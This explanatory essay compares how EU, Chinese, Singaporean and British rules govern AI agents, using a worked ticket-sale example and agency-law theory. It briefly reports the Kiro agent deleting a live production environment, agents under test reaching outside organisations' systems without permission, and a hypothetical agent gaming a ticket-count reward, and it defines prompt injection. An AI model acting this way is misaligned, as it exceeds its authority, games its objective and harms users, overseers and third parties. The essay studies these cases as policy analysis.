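Before selling a high-risk agent, its provider must assess the risks, test the system, document it and show that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. While the agent runs, it must keep logs automatically, and a person must be able to oversee and stop it. After the sale, the provider must monitor the agent's performance and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU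 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An agent that buys concert tickets is not on the Act's high-risk list. Its provider mainly has to ensure that people who deal with it directly know it is an AI system. A consumer who uses it privately has no duties under the Act. The developer of the underlying language model has separate duties, which are stricter for the most powerful models.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. For example, the Act requires accuracy, which can be judged only against a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single allocation is correct. The robustness requirement suits agents better, but the Act's text focuses on technical backups and contains little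 about an agent whose aims drift over weeks of use.

Human oversight is another weak point. The Act calls for a stop button, which helps only if there is a safe state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. Stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have restored the environment. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that control depends less on human attention than on automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour.

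The Act also divides responsibility for misuse awkwardly. Model developers must address it, while a company that builds an agent on someone else's model has only general cybersecurity duties. The Act lists poisoned training data as an attack but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Its data rules are written for a finite collection that the provider can check before launch, but an agent keeps gathering data as it works.

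The most important gap for shared resources is in the code of practice that model developers can follow to show compliance. The code acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. But according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, it offers no guidance on how to reduce these risks or whether model developers are responsible for them. They want the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, to settle the question.

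### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act of November 2026 directly addresses agents that make purchases. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would cover software that can make contracts for its user without human intervention. The definition does not depend on how the software works. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal, cites the law firm Bristows' view that the definition could include simple shopping tools with fixed rules.

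The duties fall on the business that offers the agent, including a retailer with its own shopping assistant. When a consumer first uses the agent, the business must ask for a choice among three settings:

- The consumer confirms every contract.
- The consumer confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent makes contracts without confirmation.

The consumer can change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show key information such as the price and the seller's identity. Consumers keep their ordinary rights after a purchase, even if the agent acted alone.

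Under the proposal's strictest rule, if the business receives payment for proposing a contract or has any other conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the setting. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by sellers would have to ask first. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, describes the aim as preventing "double agents".

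This rule is easier to enforce than the general duty of loyalty in the draft AI AGENT Act, because a regulator can check payments. It is unclear whether a commission that a seller pays only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the sale. It is also unclear how strictly the rule applies to a retailer's assistant, which always has an interest in selling the retailer's goods. On a strict reading, the assistant could never buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking.

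The Commission could impose the 6% fine only in cases it investigates itself. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), these cases involve infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, covering two-thirds of the EU's population. Consumers and competitors could also sue. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, and the text may change a good deal before then.

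The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong thing, who bears the loss would depend on which of 27 national legal systems applies. William Fry also notes that the ban on manipulative interfaces protects consumers, and it is uncertain whether the ban would apply to a shop that misleads the agent with hidden text. Shops would have no duty to admit agents.

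### China's opinions and Singapore's framework

Three Chinese government bodies jointly issued the opinions on agents, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Sinocism's translation defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Despite the name, opinions of this kind express government policy that officials are expected to turn into more specific measures.

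The plans include a registration platform and tools for testing agents, which would mostly apply before an agent starts work. The developer or operator should also set clear limits on the agent's decisions before it runs, and control its behaviour while it is running. The opinions also call for safer suppliers and for rules that vary with the type of agent and its level of risk. They set out no separate system of compensation or fines, so existing laws, such as those on data security and consumer protection, determine what a company owes after an agent causes harm.

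A Chinese court has already issued a binding order about an agent. Mondaq describes an unfair-competition case in the Guangzhou Internet Court over open-source software that could click and send messages on a chat platform for its user. In an interim ruling, the court ordered the defendant to stop offering the software and to stop using deep system permissions to get around the platform's protections. It held that such an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit gave much more weight to the user's role, though that case involved a computer-crime law.

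Singapore's framework, published by the government agency IMDA, gives more practical detail. Before deploying an agent, an organisation should consider how much error the task can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether its actions can be undone. It should also consider the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to outsiders. Each agent should have its own identity, a record of whom it acts for and no more access than that person has.

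While the agent works, people should approve actions that are high-risk, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and the organisation should check that these approvals are effective. The organisation should also keep records, continue monitoring the agent and remain accountable for its actions. Users also have responsibilities, so the organisation should tell them what the agent can do and which data it may use.

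HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up framework with China's top-down document, which prioritises 19 areas of use, including energy, healthcare and the courts. A company can apply Singapore's advice immediately, and the agency can revise it without new legislation. But the advice is voluntary, so careless organisations can ignore it.

### The case for relying on existing law

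British regulators have mostly explained how existing law applies to agents. In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises businesses to train and test the agent to respect customers' rights before deployment, have a person check its decisions while it works, and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers.

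The joint statement covers personal agents, which act for consumers. The CMA issued it with the regulators of finance, data protection and communications, its partners in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes how current rules apply to these agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), businesses should consider how consumers give an agent permission, how they learn of commercial interests behind its recommendations, who is responsible for mistakes, and how to put them right.

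Individual regulators have given more specific advice. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects companies to check whether an agent that moves money or arranges loans needs authorisation. The FCA also expects financial firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and whether to accept payments it orders. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests that an organisation register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. Such a register would be an internal version of the public registries researchers have proposed.

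The approach had an early test when Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain in November 2026. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what regulators expected of companies launching personal agents. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that regulators wanted companies to meet all legal requirements before launch and reassess them after product changes. By 24 November, Meta had amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to let the ICO monitor Muse. Regulators obtained both concessions without a new law, though the monitoring is voluntary.

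Speed is a good argument for this approach, because consumer law already covers an agent that misleads someone, whereas Article 26 cannot apply for at least a year. General duties can also cover conduct that no legislator foresaw, while a law that defines agents narrowly encourages companies to design products just outside the definition.

Courts do not need a special law to reject the excuse that software acted on its own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

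But old rules are not always this easy to apply. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO that agents raise some new legal questions, such as how to handle permissions that keep changing. An agent with access to its user's inbox also processes information about people who have never used it. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

It can be hard to establish which of several agents caused a loss. Existing law is even less useful when the harm comes from thousands of lawful actions.

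### A ticket sale that empties lawfully

Suppose a concert hall puts 12,000 seats on sale. The ticket shop lets each customer hold up to four seats for ten minutes before paying. Over the first five minutes, 3,000 people each send an agent, at a steady ten per second. Each person wants two seats, but every agent holds two pairs to offer a choice, then buys one pair and releases the other.

The table shows how the position after five minutes depends on how long each agent takes to decide or get an answer from its principal.

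| Time each agent holds its seats | Seats on hold | Seats sold | Seats available to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 400 | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| 1 minute | 2,400 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 5 minutes | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, anyone who arrives without an agent finds no seats available, although the agents will buy only half of them. Each agent stays within the shop's limit and does what its principal wants.

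Article 26 could make this problem worse. Asking for confirmation protects a buyer from an unwanted purchase, but it also makes the agent hold seats for longer, which can leave fewer for everyone else. Many consumers would probably choose to require confirmation. In one survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

None of the five texts clearly reaches the combined effect:

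- Under the AI Act, a ticket agent is not a high-risk system. Developers of the most powerful models must assess large-scale risks to society, but an empty ticket sale would hardly qualify.
- The Digital Fairness Act would also regulate the ticket shop. A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions transparency rules for virtual queues and for tickets whose prices change with demand. These would inform buyers without limiting how many seats agents hold.
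- China's registration platform might eventually help officials find the agents' operators. The opinions set no limit on what all the agents take together.
- An organisation that follows Singapore's framework would probably rate a hold as low-risk, because it is reversible and expires by itself.
- Under British consumer law, the shop might mislead people if it described the concert as sold out while the seats were only on hold. Correcting the message would not free any seats.

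Older laws on ticket-buying software don't cover this case either. A 2016 US law and 2018 British regulations target people who use software to get around purchase limits, and EU law bans traders from reselling tickets they obtained this way. These agents kept to the limit and resold nothing. They also made no agreement with one another, so competition law is unlikely to apply.

The shop could solve much of the problem itself. If it cut the holding time to one minute, at most 2,400 seats would be on hold at once. It could also draw lots among verified customers, so that agents gained no advantage from being faster than people. In China, the double-permission rule would let the shop refuse agents that didn't accept such conditions, and the EU proposal wouldn't force it to admit them.

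A law could require large ticket shops to adopt these measures, much as US trading rules require exchanges to halt trading after a large fall in prices. The law would address the agents' combined effect, so nobody would have to prove that a particular agent was at fault. It would have to allow for differences between sales, because a one-minute hold may be too short for a disabled customer or someone buying for a family.

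If one company supplied all 3,000 agents, a regulator could order it to stagger their requests or hold only two seats for each customer. If dozens of companies supplied them, each might see only a small, harmless share of the demand, and only the shop would be certain to see the total.

### Agency law and its limits

When someone asks an estate agent to sell a house, the law of agency determines what the agent may do and who is legally responsible for it. Contracts the agent makes within its authority bind the client, known as the principal, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. US common law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so a program cannot be an agent in this legal sense. The legal scholar Noam Kolt nevertheless argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents help identify what can go wrong with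 AI agents.

Kolt identifies three problems that human and AI agents share. An agent often has more information than its principal about its own actions. It needs some discretion, because nobody can write instructions for every case. It may also serve interests other than the principal's, such as those of the company that built it.

People usually manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt doubts that any of them will work as well for AI agents.

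Money can't motivate software the way a commission can motivate an estate agent to get a good price. Developers can instead train a system to pursue a measurable goal, but it may then find ways to score well without doing what they wanted. For instance, an agent rewarded for the number of tickets it secures might learn to hold far more than its user needs.

AI agents are hard to monitor because they can act faster than people can follow and on a much larger scale, and because the reasons for their decisions are often unclear. If each of the 3,000 ticket agents took 20 steps, a person who spent five seconds on each step would need 83 hours to review them all. Another AI system could review the steps, but someone would then have to check that system.

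Enforcement against human agents works partly because they fear dismissal, lawsuits or a bad reputation. An AI agent has no property to lose and cannot be sued, so any penalty has to fall on the company or person responsible for it.

A Singapore case shows how courts can connect a program's actions to a person. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led programs to trade two currencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the company that had profited, sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of an obvious mistake. In 2020, the Court of Appeal judged the mistake by what the programmer of B2C2's software had known when writing it, and a majority ruled for B2C2. This test is much harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote down how it would respond to a given price.

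Kolt proposes new legal and technical systems based on the principles of visibility, liability and inclusivity. Visibility means that others can identify agents and find out what they do. Liability means holding people and companies responsible for harm in a way that encourages them to prevent it. Inclusivity means designing agents to take account of the interests of people other than their users.

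Inclusivity matters most in the ticket sale, where an agent's loyalty to its principal can harm other buyers. A perfectly loyal agent would hold four seats because this benefits its principal, who bears little of the resulting harm. The ordinary duty of loyalty therefore gives the agent no reason to hold fewer seats unless the law or the shop's rules require it. A duty towards other buyers could give it a reason, but that duty would need a definite standard, such as holding no more seats than the principal intends to buy.

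### Duties that rise with autonomy

Another proposal is to impose stricter duties on agents that act more independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, provides a possible scale of five levels, defined by the role that remains for the user. The table applies these levels to ticket buying and adds duties that a legislator might attach to each level, on top of those in the rows above.

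| User's role | What the ticket agent does | Possible added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Carries out each step on request | Accurate information about prices and seats |
| Collaborator | Shares the search with the user | A record of who made each choice |
| Consultant | Leads the search and asks about preferences | Disclosure of commercial interests |
| Approver | Holds seats and asks before paying | A spending limit |
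| Observer | Buys tickets alone, though the user can stop it | Independent testing and insurance |

Feng and colleagues separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, because a developer can give a capable model a narrow role. They suggest certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have in a given environment. A shop could then accept only agents that ask before paying.

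The scale could also help divide liability. It makes sense to hold a user responsible for a purchase they chose, but much less sense if the agent chose it and the user could only watch. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly moves responsibility for how a self-driving car drives from the person in the driver's seat to the company behind the system.

A company could abuse such a scale by adding confirmation requests that users approve without reading. The agent would then count as less autonomous and face lighter duties, even though its user had no more real control. A regulator would have to test whether users notice mistakes, for example by showing volunteers some purchases with the wrong date or price.

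Autonomy is also a poor measure of harm to others. An agent that tidies its owner's calendar without supervision may affect nobody else, while the ticket agents empty the sale because they wait for human approval. Singapore's framework considers autonomy alongside the agent's access, its task and whether its actions are reversible. But these factors describe one deployment at a time, so they do not measure how many similar agents are using the same resource.

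### Official responses to the incidents of summer 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents that developers were testing reached the systems of outside organisations without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers involved.

On 8 October, the ICO announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, stresses that these were only enquiries, still under way, and that the regulator had not imposed penalties or found anyone in breach. The ICO also said that ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to protect personal data, and that it was monitoring whether they followed through.

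The announcement did not create new obligations, but the ICO has binding powers under data protection law, including powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers apply only when personal data is involved, so the ICO would have little basis for acting if an agent disrupted a company's servers without processing any.

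Most of the texts compared above concern agents that businesses offer to customers or use in their work, so they do not fit accidents during testing well. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It may be unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay inside a laboratory's own systems. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act would not apply, because it covers only agents that a business makes available to consumers.

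Computer-crime laws protect the outside organisation, but they usually apply only if a person intended the access. Britain's basic hacking offence also requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. A developer who did not expect its agent to leave the test could still face a negligence claim, and a court would then consider whether its precautions were reasonable. The affected organisation would have to prove its loss and would need the developer's records to show what had gone wrong.
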